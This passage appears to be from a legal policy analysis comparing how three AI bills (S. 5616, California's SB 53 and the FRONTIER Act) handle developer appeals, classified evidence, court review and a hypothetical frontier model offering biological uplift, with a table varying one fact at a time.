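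S. 5616 gave developers few means of challenging a decision. The Under Secretary had to give them an explanation and any technical feedback the office considered appropriate, but did not have to share the evidence. The bill let them appeal only to the Secretary of Commerce, the Under Secretary's superior. It did not provide for court review, although general administrative law would probably have let a developer sue after a final decision.

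The FRONTIER Act is more generous to developers. A developer has 10 days to request a hearing on a provisional order, and the Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days. The Secretary must give the developer "all information on which the Secretary relied" and show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The disclosure requirement has no exception for classified material, although the bill allows redactions when the Secretary publishes an order and a classified annex when the Secretary reports to Congress.

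A Secretary who relied on a classified nuclear baseline would therefore have to show the evidence to developer employees with security clearances, or leave it out and defend the order with the remaining evidence. The drafters could add an exception for classified evidence, but the developer might then claim that it had no fair chance to respond. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the federal appeals court in Washington held that a Chinese-owned company had a right to see and answer the unclassified evidence behind an order to give up its wind farms near a Navy site, but did not extend that right to classified evidence. The same court would hear appeals under the FRONTIER Act.

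The bill would also prevent a developer from challenging a provisional order in court, except on constitutional grounds, until the Secretary had issued a final one, which could be up to 45 days later. The court could then overturn the final order only if it was arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Judges applying this standard usually don't choose the best baseline themselves, but they would be more likely to reject an order that compared novices using the model with graduates working without it, or that ignored the government's own published method.

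The bill may discourage the Secretary from publishing a method. The final order must include a technical assessment that applies the Secretary's methods only if the Secretary has published ones that bear on the finding. Publishing a careful baseline would give developers a standard to use in court, which the Secretary could avoid by publishing nothing and arguing from the general evidence.

Having a second cleared laboratory check the secret grades, as suggested earlier, would also help a judge. If the two laboratories agreed on 48 of 50 plans, the judge would have some reason to trust a result that the developer couldn't inspect.

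### One model under three laws

Suppose a large company wants to sell a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. In a harmless biological trial, 5% of novices succeed with the tools that S. 5616 permits, and 12% succeed with the new model when its safeguards are off. A rival's covered model, already on sale, produces the same 12% success rate. The facts the new model provides are all in published papers, but its advice on failed experiments isn't. A successful attack would injure hundreds of people, and 20% of attackers can get around the new model's safeguards.

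Under S. 5616, the uplift is 7 percentage points, because the comparison person can't use the rival's model. The Under Secretary would then consider the safeguards. If only the 20% of attackers who can get around them gain anything, the average uplift falls to 1.4 points. The bill would let the Under Secretary either treat that as sufficient mitigation and do nothing, or decide that 1.4 points is too much for a biological weapon and ban the model.

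Under SB 53, the rival's chatbot doesn't count as a public source, and the papers don't contain the troubleshooting advice. If the advice is expert-level and the risk is foreseeable and material, the company must assess and disclose it as a catastrophic risk under its framework, but can then release the model.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the company would argue that the rival's model makes the same assistance publicly available. If the court agreed, the Secretary could not suspend the new model on this ground. If the court excluded other foundation models from the comparison, the Secretary could issue an order after finding that the danger was present or impending. The government would also have to explain why it was suspending the new model and not the rival's.

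The next table changes one fact at a time.

| Change | S. 5616 | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ban possible | Assess and disclose | Depends on whether the rival's model counts |
| No rival offers similar help | Ban possible | Assess and disclose | Suspension possible if the risk is imminent |
| A public manual gives the same help, and novices using it also reach 12% | No measured uplift | Probably excluded | Probably excluded |
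| The model helps a person carry out a billion-dollar cyberattack | Ban possible | Outside the definition if the person stays in control | Suspension possible if it helps with a "cyber weapon" and the risk is imminent |
| A successful attack would injure 40 people | Ban possible | Below the threshold | Below the threshold |
| The company uses the model only internally | No review | Still within the definition | Suspension possible if the risk is imminent |

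The manual changes the result under S. 5616 only if the control group finds and uses it. If only 1 novice in 20 found it, the measured baseline would hardly rise, and the evaluator would still report an uplift of nearly 7 points. Under SB 53, the developer could cite the same manual and say the information was already public.
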